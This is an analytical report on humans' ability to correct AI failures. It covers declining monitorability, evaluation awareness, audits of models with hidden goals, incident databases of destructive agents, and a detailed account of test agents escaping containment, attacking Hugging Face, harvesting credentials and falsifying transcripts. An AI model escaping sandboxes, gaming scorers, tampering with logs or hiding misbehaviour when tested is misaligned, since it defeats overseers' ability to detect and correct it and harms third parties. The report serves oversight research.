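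The developers' findings agree with AISI's. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* says OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well Astra's written reasoning could reveal its behaviour. According to Ifeng Tech, Google DeepMind acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than its earlier models. OpenAI also reported that its agents had tried to alter records of their own activity. These attempts were visible in the agents' reasoning, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully altered the reasoning itself.

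Mills (2026), in *AI models are becoming unknowable*, points out that models may be getting safer and harder to monitor at the same time. If so, there could be fewer failures overall, but people would be less likely to notice the ones that remained. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against behaviour that is hard to disguise or takes long reasoning to plan, but it sees no sign that the decline in monitorability will reverse by itself.

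### Models that suspect a test

*Evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, is a particular problem for audits. In one of AISI's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model's behaviour matches its developers' intentions. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

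The worst case would be a model that behaves well whenever it suspects it is being tested. Suppose it would otherwise misbehave in 1% of runs. If it never suspected a test, a thousand runs would almost certainly expose the problem. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, only 40 of the thousand would be informative, and the chance of seeing any misbehaviour would fall to about 33%.

But a model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a stricter measure from Anthropic's own audits. AI reviewers examined the model's activations and judged whether awareness of a test had shaped an important choice. They found signs of this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little indication of whether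 this awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, nobody can correct the audit results for the effect of awareness.

Believing that a situation is simulated can make a model behave worse. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

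Investigators who believed the model's written reasoning could therefore conclude that it had made an honest mistake about its surroundings. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat harmful behaviour as important evidence of a fault even if the model wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a simulation.

### Audits of models with a planted goal

Researchers can measure how well an audit works by training a fault into a model and asking others to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports an exercise in which three of four human teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting the system that scored its answers in training. Four teams are too few to give a reliable success rate. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes a later test in which an AI investigator, given a challenge from the human exercises,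 also uncovered the hidden goal. AI investigators can repeat the same audit many times, which people can't do once they know the answer.

*AuditBench* expanded the test to 56 versions of an open model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours and not to admit it. For example, some versions subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests, and others invented citations about AI safety. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each version, then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An audit counted as successful if any of the ten was right.

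The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of audits using ordinary conversation alone. The most useful additional tool, in which a second AI wrote many varied openings for the model to continue, raised the rate to 58.0%. But results depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. For the hardest group, the success rate averaged 22.2% across all the tools, and no tool improved it by more than about two percentage points.

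Tools that examine activations were less effective overall than the best conversational tools, though they sometimes helped a great deal. In one set of audits, when the investigator could only converse with the model, it found a hidden bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts. When it could also see which concepts were active inside the model, it succeeded in 8. Other tools hindered the investigator. One meant to make models more honest often led them to report faults they didn't have, and the investigator wasted time on these false leads.

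Repeating an audit should help, but less than it would if the attempts were independent. Five independent audits, each with a 22% chance of success, would find the fault about 71% of the time. In practice, an investigator tends to find some behaviours nearly every time and miss others repeatedly. Five audits would also produce up to 50 guesses, and somebody would have to work out which was true.

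These rates may be too low for today's audits, because Haiku 4.5 is much weaker than the best current models. But they may be too high for real faults. Sheshadri and colleagues note that training a model to have one specific behaviour can leave clear traces in its activations, whereas a fault that develops gradually during ordinary training may not. Some faults also need more than conversation to detect. In another exercise, auditors couldn't tell from questioning alone which models were deliberately underperforming.

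### Reading a model's activations

If models write down less of their reasoning, inspectors will have to rely more on activations. *Interpretability* researchers try to explain what these numbers represent. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating activations into ordinary language. One copy of a model describes a set of activations in words, and a second copy tries to reconstruct the original numbers from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction more accurate.

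Anthropic tested the method on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have one hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as adding chocolate to every recipe. An AI auditor that had other interpretability tools, but neither the method nor the data that produced the motivation, identified the motivation less than 3% of the time. With the method, it succeeded 12% to 15% of the time.

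The method also detected suspicions of being tested that models hadn't expressed. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, the descriptions showed signs of such suspicion 16% of the time, although Claude never mentioned it. The rate was 26% on a popular set of programming problems and below 1% in real conversations. Anthropic can use such results to tell which tests a model treats as real, and so which tests to trust most.

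But the descriptions can be wrong, and some mention details that never appeared in the text the model was reading. An auditor can catch those errors by checking the text, but has no similar way to check a description of the model's motives. Anthropic therefore looks for themes that recur across many descriptions and tries to confirm them by other methods. Generating the descriptions also takes too much computation to do for every word of a long transcript, so the method is better suited to investigating a known incident than to continuous monitoring.

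Other interpretability methods are improving. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, reported a better way to identify the intermediate concepts a model uses while reasoning, but called the result preliminary. Developers have also lowered their expectations of how much they can explain. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how Google DeepMind's team shifted from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to solving particular safety problems. Lindsey describes a similar shift at Anthropic, made partly because investigations of real incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

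### When opacity would raise the disabling share

A model that nobody can inspect still leaves evidence elsewhere. Network equipment records which computers it contacted, banks record payments, and victims may report stolen data or broken services. Being unable to inspect the model prevents people from noticing a failure only if these other sources of evidence fail too.

Suppose inspectors reading a model's reasoning miss 10% of serious intrusions, network records miss 20%, and victims fail to report 10%. If these chances are independent, all three sources miss 2 intrusions in 1,000. If the reasoning becomes less informative and inspectors miss 40%, the figure rises to 8 in 1,000. If the agent can also erase the network records, it rises to 40 in 1,000. Losing monitorability is therefore most dangerous when tight coupling also lets the agent tamper with other evidence. Keeping the network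 records out of the agent's reach would hold the figure at 8 in 1,000.

Other evidence may also arrive too late. In the timing example where harm doubles daily, the 7-day response would slightly exceed its limit if monitoring missed the first signs and people had to wait 3 more days for victims' complaints.

Finding the cause of a failure depends more on examining the model itself. Network records can show that an agent copied a customer database, but not whether it misunderstood an instruction or had learned a dangerous goal. A company can cut the agent off and restore the data without knowing which. But to prevent a repeat, it must either find the cause or withdraw the model, and withdrawal may be impractical if customers depend on it.

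Weaker monitoring would also let more of the ordinary failures become severe, which would not by itself raise the share of failures that disable correction. AISI's measurements are evidence that failures are becoming harder to notice and trace, but they don't measure that share because they don't distinguish failures that disable correction from recoverable ones.

The share of failures that disable correction is most likely to rise among those that leave no evidence outside the model. Suppose several ministries take advice from a model with a hidden loyalty to another country, a more capable version of a model built for *AuditBench*. The network traffic would look normal, each piece of advice might seem reasonable, and the people it harmed would have no reason to suspect the model. If audits missed the loyalty, the government's best remaining chance of detecting it would be to compare the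 advice with that of other developers' models.

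## What databases of AI incidents show

Laboratory tests can show how an AI system might escape correction, but they don't measure how often people fail to stop or repair one in practice. Incident databases offer some evidence of this, because their editors collect public reports of AI systems that caused harm or controversy. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao, Zhu and Shen of Carnegie Mellon University searched two such databases, the AI Incident Database and the AIAAIC repository, which together held 3,754 records in June 2026. They looked for records that involved one of 98 agent products, carried the tag "agentic", or had "agent" or "bot" in the title.

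After removing duplicates, the researchers had 950 candidate incidents. They checked each one against its news reports and dropped 255, mostly because the system wasn't an agent or hadn't caused an actual failure, which left 695. They also checked 280 of the 2,775 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. At that rate, the search missed about 230, so the 695 are roughly three-quarters of the relevant incidents in the two databases.

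The researchers sorted the incidents by autonomy. In 453 low-autonomy incidents, a person took part in each step, as in a conversation with a chatbot. In the other 242, the agent took the lead, and people only set the task, approved the agent's proposals or watched. The researchers also identified 12 ways the interaction could fail, all of which occurred at both levels of autonomy. One incident can count under several of them.

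Two of the researchers independently coded 139 of the incidents. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.95 for autonomy and between 0.74 and 0.93 for the failure modes, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The categories are therefore clear enough for two people to apply consistently. But both coders relied on the same news reports, so they would have repeated any errors in them.

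### Failures of noticing, stopping and repair

Four of the 12 modes concern the capacity to correct. Wang and colleagues published only the counts, so the percentages below are each count divided by the number of incidents at that level of autonomy.

| Failure mode | Low autonomy | High autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure goes undetected | 114 of 453 (25%) | 38 of 242 (16%) | 0.80 |
| No time to intervene | 6 of 453 (1%) | 54 of 242 (22%) | 0.91 |
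| Failed stop or handover | 25 of 453 (6%) | 17 of 242 (7%) | 0.91 |
| No effective repair | 22 of 453 (5%) | 20 of 242 (8%) | 0.79 |

Wang and colleagues draw no inference from the size of the counts, because the counts cover only publicly reported failures and don't measure how often agents fail. The same caution applies to the percentages.

The largest difference is in time to intervene. This follows partly from the definition of autonomy, because an agent that acts without a person at each step gives people fewer chances to step in. The lost chances still had consequences. At one financial firm, someone used a routine-sounding request to trick an agent into exporting 45,000 customer records. Nobody had to approve the export, and the firm's system logged it only after the data had left.

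Every failure in a database eventually came to light, which limits how much the first row can count against the worry that autonomous systems' failures stay hidden. "Undetected" here means that nobody noticed the error before it affected other people or later steps. For example, the consulting firm Deloitte gave the Australian government an A$440,000 report containing invented references, which an outside academic spotted after publication. An agent's changes to a company's private software may not get the outside checking that a published report does. Most of the high-autonomy incidents are also recent, so hidden errors have had less time to surface.

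The differences in stopping and repair are small. If repair had failed as rarely at high autonomy as at low autonomy, there would have been about 12 failed repairs at high autonomy instead of 20. A gap of eight cases could plausibly arise by chance even in a random sample, and these cases were not randomly sampled.

However, the kind of repair that failed did change with autonomy. It was usually correcting a false statement at low autonomy and undoing an agent's action at high autonomy. Microsoft Copilot described a German journalist as the perpetrator of crimes he had reported on, and the false claims returned three days after they were removed. When a user asked Google's Antigravity agent to clear one project's temporary files, it deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin. Another agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list while testing the booking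 system and couldn't restore the person's place.

### What other reports add

The nine-second deletion at PocketOS is one of the 54 cases in which nobody had time to intervene. The agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it found an access token on the user's computer. Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a post by PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, that the token gave access to everything in the customer's account. When the agent used the token to order the deletion, Railway's software made the attached backups look unavailable too.

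MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds* also reports the recovery that Tom's Hardware described. But the OECD entry describes "significant data loss", and Wang and colleagues recount the deletion without mentioning the recovery. Someone relying on either of those two accounts could easily count this failure as irreversible by mistake.

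Accounts of a failed attempt to stop an agent also differ. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment research at Meta, connected an agent called OpenClaw to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting her inbox anyway, and she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer (Fortune, 2026). Wang and colleagues report that the agent irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails, but in the title of the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542*, it only reportedly "tried to delete" them. According to Yue, the agent lost her instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation to save space.

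A third example seems to combine two separate faults. Wang and colleagues describe an agent from Lovable, whose tool builds applications from plain-language requests, that wrote a login check backwards, so that it blocked legitimate users and admitted everyone else. They say the flaw spread unnoticed to more than 170 applications. However, SC Media describes the reversed check as a fault in a single application. TechRadar reports that this application exposed the records of more than 18,000 users, and separately that 170 of 1,645 Lovable applications had critical flaws. According to *Lovable Vulnerability Explained* (2025) by Superblocks, which sells a rival tool, the 170 had missing or weak rules about which database rows each user could read.

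Such a mix-up matters little for a classification, which needs only a real example of each kind of failure. It matters more for measuring how far failures spread before people notice them.

### Reversibility depends on deployment

Wang and colleagues argue that what people can see, stop and undo depends heavily on how an organisation deploys an agent, not only on the underlying model. PocketOS, for example, could have reversed the deletion if the agent had carried it out through Railway's website.

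The way an AI agent is deployed can defeat an existing safeguard, as happened with Amazon's coding agent Kiro in December 2025. An engineer assigned Kiro to fix a bug, and it inherited the engineer's access rights, which let it bypass the rule that two people normally had to approve changes to live systems. The agent's fix was to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on, which took an Amazon cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. Amazon tightened its review requirements afterwards.

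Written instructions are a weaker safeguard than access limits, because an agent can fail to follow them. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a live database although its user had repeatedly told it to change nothing. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026) tested such failures by recreating real incidents and changing one feature of the environment at a time. When the user's message restated a rule, the harm rate was still 67% to 80%. In 64 of 164 harmful sessions, the agent had read something that revealed the hazard before it acted, such as a list of empty placeholder files. But it didn't name the hazard in its own text before acting in any of the 164, so someone monitoring that text would have had no explicit warning.

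If the ability to reverse a failure depends on how the model is deployed, the share of severe failures that disable correction won't necessarily fall as models improve. A more careful model might make fewer mistakes, but its owner might respond by giving it wider access and removing approval steps. The remaining mistakes would then be harder to undo. An owner using the same model could avoid this by keeping backups out of the agent's reach.

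### Analyses that look for recovery

Few incident collections record whether people recovered. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of agent failures and security flaws. It includes a field for reversibility, but the sources covered this too poorly to analyse. For 390 of the records, the sources also didn't show whether a safeguard had worked.

The registry shows how differences in the way failures come to light can create a misleading link between autonomy and harm. Among generative AI systems that had acted themselves, someone was harmed in 8% of records involving simple assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But many of the assistant records came from security researchers who had demonstrated a flaw without hurting anyone. When Kumar and colleagues gave each level of autonomy in the full registry the same mix of demonstrations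 and real events, the figures were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents. A similar difference could distort the comparison of the 695 incidents.

*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (Hapuarachchi, 2026) focuses on recovery in 38 agent products and 12 research systems. It found 128 public reports of someone using a recovery feature in real work. Only 19 described a full recovery, while 54 described a partial one, 45 a failure and 10 an unclear result. Resuming from a saved point fully worked in 1 of 27 reports, and undoing the agent's changes fully worked in 1 of 15. One user of the coding tool Aider undid a bad edit and lost some of their own work in the process.

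Logs worked better. They led to full recovery in 7 of 25 reports and never failed outright, because people could use them to work out what had happened and repair the damage. But none of the products had a general way to undo an agent's actions in outside systems, for example by cancelling an order it had placed.

Hapuarachchi warns against treating these results as failure rates. Most of the evidence comes from GitHub pages where users report problems, and few people report there that a recovery feature worked. Suppose people use such a feature 10,000 times and it fully works 9,000 times. If they report one success in 1,000 and one failure in 20, there will be 9 reports of success and 50 of failure. Only 15% of the reports would describe a full recovery, the same proportion as in the study, even though the feature worked 90% of the time.

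Researchers can avoid this problem by examining complete recordings of agents' work, including runs that nobody complained about. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), an AI reviewer flagged 65 unsafe actions in such recordings and classed 75% as irreversible. The agents acknowledged no risk in 97% of them, and a simple search for suspicious text patterns would have missed 77%. The number of actions flagged depended on which model reviewed the recordings. The 75% also isn't an estimate of the share of failures that disable correction, since an irreversible action may do little damage or leave people fully able to investigate it and prevent a repeat.

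### Why the records cannot give the disabling share

The 695 incidents range in severity from a chatbot user's suicide to an Apple notification that announced a darts champion before the final. Neither database records whether people could undo the outcome. Among the incidents described here, some of the clearest permanent losses were small, such as one person's files or a place on a waiting list, while Railway and Amazon restored much larger systems. Large companies may keep better backups. There are exceptions, such as the agent that erased months of work on a television series, according to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*.

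The databases also depend on what the press covers. According to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), the AI Incident Database draws almost entirely on English-language media, which favour surprising or controversial events. Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reported that an agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, which makes a better story than an agent that a colleague quietly stops. This preference could make irreversible failures look more common than they are. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that under-reporting is growing as AI becomes routine, so a trend in the records may reflect changes in journalists' interest rather than in the failures themselves.

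Both databases are especially likely to miss slow failures. They define an incident as a single event, as *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) points out, so they rarely include harm that accumulates. A hospital whose doctors gradually lost their skills would probably not appear until a patient died, and might not appear even then.

The most serious gap in these databases is the failures that nobody noticed. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) lists the stages an incident must pass to enter a public database. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause and make a record that survives. Someone must then report the incident, and the database must pick up the report and accept it as relevant. A failure that disables correction can block the first three stages by destroying the evidence.

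Suppose an ordinary severe failure has an 80% chance of passing each of those three stages, and a correction-disabling one has a 40% chance. About 51% of the ordinary failures would pass all three, but only 6% of the disabling ones. If 30% of severe failures actually disabled correction, they would make up only about 5% of the severe failures in the database. The press's interest in dramatic losses creates a bias in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which bias is stronger.

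Even a small number of missing incidents could change the comparison between levels of autonomy. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends calculating the lowest and highest rates that the missing cases would allow. If the records omit 10% of failures at each level, the true rate of failed repair could be anywhere from 4% to 14% at low autonomy and from 7% to 17% at high autonomy, depending on how many of the missing failures people could repair. Because these ranges overlap, the records couldn't show which level of autonomy had the higher rate. They could do so only if they omitted less than about 3% of failures. The difference in time to intervene would still hold if the records omitted up to about 17%.

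Nobody knows how many incidents the databases omit, though researchers can try to estimate the number from how many incidents two databases share. The same paper recommends using companies' internal logs, which can include *near misses*, failures caught before they did harm. Few companies publish such logs. For now, researchers can learn more about how long people took to notice and repair a failure from detailed investigations of single incidents, such as the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

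## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach as a test of correction

Over a weekend in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's computer systems. Hugging Face, OpenAI and a small team of outside investigators each published an account. Together, the accounts show when people noticed the failure, how they traced it, who decided to stop it and how much they could repair.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can use a specified flaw to break into software. It had switched off some of the models' usual safeguards to measure their full ability, and it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned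 to release, and about 5% on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

### Warnings in May, June and early July

The agents got their software packages from Artifactory, a storage service that OpenAI ran so that the agents wouldn't need the internet. In May, agents in training found that they could also leave notes for one another there. One agent left a note asking whether any other agent had a copy of a file it lacked. By 26 May, agents had found a way to reach the internet through Artifactory. An internal team noticed both the notes and the forbidden internet access at about that time, according to OpenAI's technical report.

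That was nearly eight weeks before OpenAI shut the tests down. In the meantime, OpenAI trained the research model that would lead the attack. That training began on 11 June, and the model could use the messages earlier agents had left, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference.

On 27 June, a security tool alerted OpenAI to scanning inside its research network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym test and saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move around the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop.

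Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it went down. Responders then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took it offline, preserved its stored data, revoked the agents' access and set up a clean copy. OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July. Just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again by another route.

People had noticed something wrong on all three occasions, and the tests continued because of what they then decided. Responders had found the message exchange in June, but OpenAI says the leaders in charge of incident response were unaware of it, or of its significance, in early July. The warnings may have been easier to dismiss because staff who know that a hacking test is under way can mistake signs of hacking for a normal result. Advanced AI could still make such mistakes more common, because a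 company that runs tens of thousands of agents will often see strange behaviour and may come to ignore it.

### The attack and the response

On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task set up a message board in Artifactory and asked for help. About 1,200 agents eventually used the board, and by 13 July they had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face to look for information that would help them cheat.

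On 10 July, an agent found login credentials for Hugging Face that somebody had left exposed online, and shared them on the board. At 04:38 UTC on Saturday 11 July, an agent first obtained internal data from a Hugging Face server. That afternoon, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's machines. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

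At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same time. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process probably ended their runs, but couldn't identify it. The remaining agents continued to collect credentials and copied four private code repositories. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the intrusion public on 16 July, when the company still didn't know which model was behind it. OpenAI says it contacted Hugging Face the next day, while Willison says it did so the same day. OpenAI got in touch only as a customer worried about its own data.

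At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. Staff connected the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the tests at 17:37. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack, and had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory during its own investigation. The two companies then realised that they were probably investigating the same incident, and OpenAI (2026) said so publicly on 21 July.

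### How each step of correction went

The table gives both companies' scores on the four parts of the capacity to correct. Hugging Face did better at noticing, and OpenAI's weakest step was authorising a stop.

| Step | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Good: about 2 days after the first breach | Poor: 8 days after the first breach, through an alert about something else |
| Trace | Good: rebuilt the attack, but could not at first identify its source | Good once it began: found the link within about a day |
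| Authorise | Good: cut off access itself | Poor: let the test continue in June, then took 5.5 hours on 19 July |
| Repair | Mostly good: rebuilt its systems, but could not undo the copying of private data | Mixed: the first repair failed within days, the second was far more thorough |

Hugging Face noticed the attack with the help of a language model that sorts its security alerts. The company has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. The activity behind OpenAI's alert on 19 July was an attack on OpenAI's own systems and played no part in the Hugging Face breach.

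Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found no agent that tried to alert a person, though three to six considered it. Many knew that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher, but such restraint was rare. If each of 1,200 agents had had an independent 1% chance of reporting the attack, the chance that none reported it would have been about 1 in 170,000. So either each agent's chance of reporting was much lower than 1%, or the agents, nearly all copies of one model, tended to make the same decision. Some agents saw no way to contact a person, so OpenAI could test whether agents would use a reporting channel if they had one.

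Tracing worked because several organisations held separate records. While Hugging Face was forcing the agents out, it recovered some of their logs from an outside machine they had used as a base. It matched these with its own logs and reconstructed about 17,600 actions (Hugging Face, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, 2026, summary reproduced in Schneier, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, 2026). OpenAI had the agents' transcripts, including their written reasoning, and the contents of the message board.

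Both companies at first thought the agents wanted to steal the test's answers. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the reasoning that most were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, although many wanted the answers too. Hiding the answers better would therefore not have removed the main motive.

OpenAI also found causes it could act on. The 898 tasks included 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Earlier training had also rewarded the research model for similar cheating. But containment made it harder to trace the causes further, because once OpenAI had locked the model away, neither its own researchers nor Wijk and colleagues could run it to test their explanations.

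On 19 July, the delay in stopping the tests gave the agents time to reach some of the means of correcting them. Two hours and 40 minutes after the alert, they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials to interfere with the tool. In the earlier attack, agents had also gained access to Hugging Face's internal messaging system, which staff might need to coordinate a response.

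Nobody outside OpenAI could quickly order it to stop the tests. Hugging Face didn't yet know who was responsible, and could only close its own systems and report the intrusion to the police. Schneier, a security expert, later asked why the authorities weren't charging OpenAI under the main US anti-hacking law. A prosecution might deter carelessness, but it would come too late to contain an attack that lasted a few days.

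Repair took OpenAI several attempts. Its clean copy of Artifactory in early July contained none of the old messages. But the research model had been trained while agents were using the earlier message board, and its agents set up a new one within about a day of the tests resuming. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control. OpenAI then rebuilt the affected systems and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every version of the research model, but it found another on 29 July. Fortune (2026) reported that JFrog, which makes Artifactory, has fixed the flaw that gave the agents internet access.

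The agents moved faster than either company's responders, but correction still succeeded. In the timing model's terms, coupling was loose enough that the logs, the staff and the authority to act all survived. The stolen credentials suggest that coupling might soon have tightened.

### Altered transcripts

Some agents tampered with the evidence. At least 96 of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, or about 7%, contained false entries. The agents had found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another. In one trial, a command that should have returned the word "REAL" appeared to return "SPOOFTEST".

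The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, which they believed would read their transcripts to check whether they had completed the tasks honestly. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer. All the alterations that Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious trials, and the researchers saw little sign that the agents wanted to deceive people. An agent had to take steps that were visible in its transcript before it could falsify an entry. The agents also showed little interest in disguising their written reasoning, where they often discussed the plan openly.

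However, the method spread quickly. An agent announced it on the message board on the afternoon of 9 July, and at least 30 agents had used it by the end of the day. Other agents looked for ways to delete existing entries in their transcripts. One idea was to force a restart, which would have erased recent entries, but Wijk and colleagues found no evidence that any agent managed it. They also caution that they could have missed a more careful forgery.

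OpenAI states in its technical report that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the altered transcripts unless OpenAI keeps a separate log that the agents couldn't reach. Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report when they published theirs, so they did not address the discrepancy. In future investigations, a clean log would let investigators detect false entries by comparing the two versions. Without one, they would have to rely on records from outside the agents' environment, such as Hugging Face's.

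### Using AI to investigate AI

People could not have read all this evidence in time without AI. At one minute per action, one person would have needed more than seven working weeks to review the 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered. Hugging Face says its AI agents did in hours what would usually take days.

Hugging Face nearly lost this advantage. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own computers. Hugging Face now advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an attack, but a hospital or small business might not have the computers or staff to run one. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders fuller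 access to its models, but a company that joins only after an attack has already lost time.

Wijk and colleagues had even more to read. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the message board held 1.2 million relevant entries. Over six days at OpenAI's offices, they used about $400,000 in free computing credits to have GPT-5.6 Sol analyse the material. Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check.

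Wijk and colleagues describe three risks in having Sol read the agents' transcripts for them. Sol made mistakes, some of which they didn't catch for some time. It often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about, so it may have made their motives look better than they were. It might also have misled the investigators deliberately. They noticed no lies, but weren't confident that they would have. Misunderstandings could also last a long time. The investigators at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in one of the agents' projects, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. That agent turned out to have directed much of the work.

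The main facts of the breach don't depend on Sol. Hugging Face rebuilt the attack from its own records with another developer's model, and the two companies established the connection by comparing credentials. The findings about motives, including the reassuring one that agents rarely tried to deceive people, are less certain because they rest largely on Sol's reading of the agents' reasoning. Repeating the searches with another developer's model would be a good check, since it would be less likely to miss the same things as Sol.

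The investigation was also less independent than an official inquiry would be. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on the questions in advance, and these did not cover how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident. OpenAI could also remove confidential information from the published report, though Wijk and colleagues say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their findings.

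### One corrected case among several escapes

The direct damage was modest. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, which all seemed to be connected with the tests, and Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or software packages. The breach therefore probably wasn't a severe failure as defined here, so it would not count towards the disabling share. It still shows how correction can survive a fast, large attack. Hugging Face kept its own logs, could cut off access without asking anyone, and had people willing to publish what they found.

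Even if the breach had been severe, we could not tell from one case how often correction fails. If 90% of severe AI failures disabled correction, there would still be a 10% chance that a given failure left it working. Published cases are also not a fair sample, for the same reasons as in the incident databases.

The agents' aims limit what the case shows about more dangerous systems. They were trying to pass a test, and they attacked whatever seemed useful for that. They had little interest in hiding from people or keeping control after the test. An AI system trying to prevent correction would have had a stronger reason to use the security credentials it found and to perfect the falsified transcripts before anyone looked at them.

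The breach may also make AI attacks look easier to notice than they usually are, because hundreds of agents attacking one company leave many traces. Anthropic's staff discovered its four break-ins only by going through stored transcripts, in one case about seven months late. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported the attack Claude Mythos 5 carried out during the institute's July test. Outsiders learned of the Anthropic and AISI incidents because the organisation running each test examined its own records and chose to disclose what it found.

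### Changes since July

OpenAI says that the monitoring it now uses would have caught the agents' early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before they breached Hugging Face. The system examines models' actions and written reasoning. Before the breach, OpenAI monitored reasoning mainly in the coding agents its staff used, and not in research tests like ExploitGym. It has since extended and revised the system, so the claim is about a safeguard that wasn't covering these agents at the time. OpenAI also made the claim in hindsight and gives no rate of false alarms. The system would become less useful if models reasoned less in readable text, as recent measurements suggest they may.

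OpenAI had another safeguard in July, which it offered to customers but had not used in these tests. In its coding product, a second model can review risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript it tested.

An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it. OpenAI had alerts on 27 June and 5 July, and the tests continued after both. Under new rules that address this, staff should pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Under that rule, the responders on 27 June should have stopped the test, because they had confirmed that the activity was real.

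Carrying out the decision is also faster. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. If OpenAI had met both this limit and the 30-minute limit for deciding on 19 July, it would have stopped the agents by about 12:34, more than two hours before they read the security credentials. Deciding would have taken 98% of the time between alert and halt.

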